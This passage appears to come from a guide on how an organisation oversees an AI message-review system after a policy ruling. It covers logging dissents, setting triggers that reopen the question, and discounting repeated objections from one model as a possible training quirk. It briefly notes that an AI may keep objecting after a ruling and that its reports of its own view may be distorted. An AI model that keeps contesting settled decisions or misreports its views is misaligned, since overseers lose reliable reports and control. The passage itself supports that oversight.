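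The ruling is now in the AI's instructions and may influence what the AI reports as its own view. It is safer to run the AI with the old definition on a sample of messages and compare the verdicts.

The organisation should record objections to each ruling in a single entry, with a running count, so that the policy owner doesn't face the same objection every day. It should also decide beforehand what would reopen the question, such as a new kind of case, a police report about a message that the AI would have flagged, or a certain number of dissents. Reviewers also need to be able to dissent, and managers shouldn't hold a dissent against a reviewer who follows the ruling.

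A high count of dissents doesn't show that the ruling is wrong, because fifty dissents from one model are closer to one opinion repeated fifty times, and that opinion may come from a quirk of the model's training. The policy owner has a much better reason to reconsider if reviewers with different backgrounds, or people who have worked on a front desk, object to the same clause.
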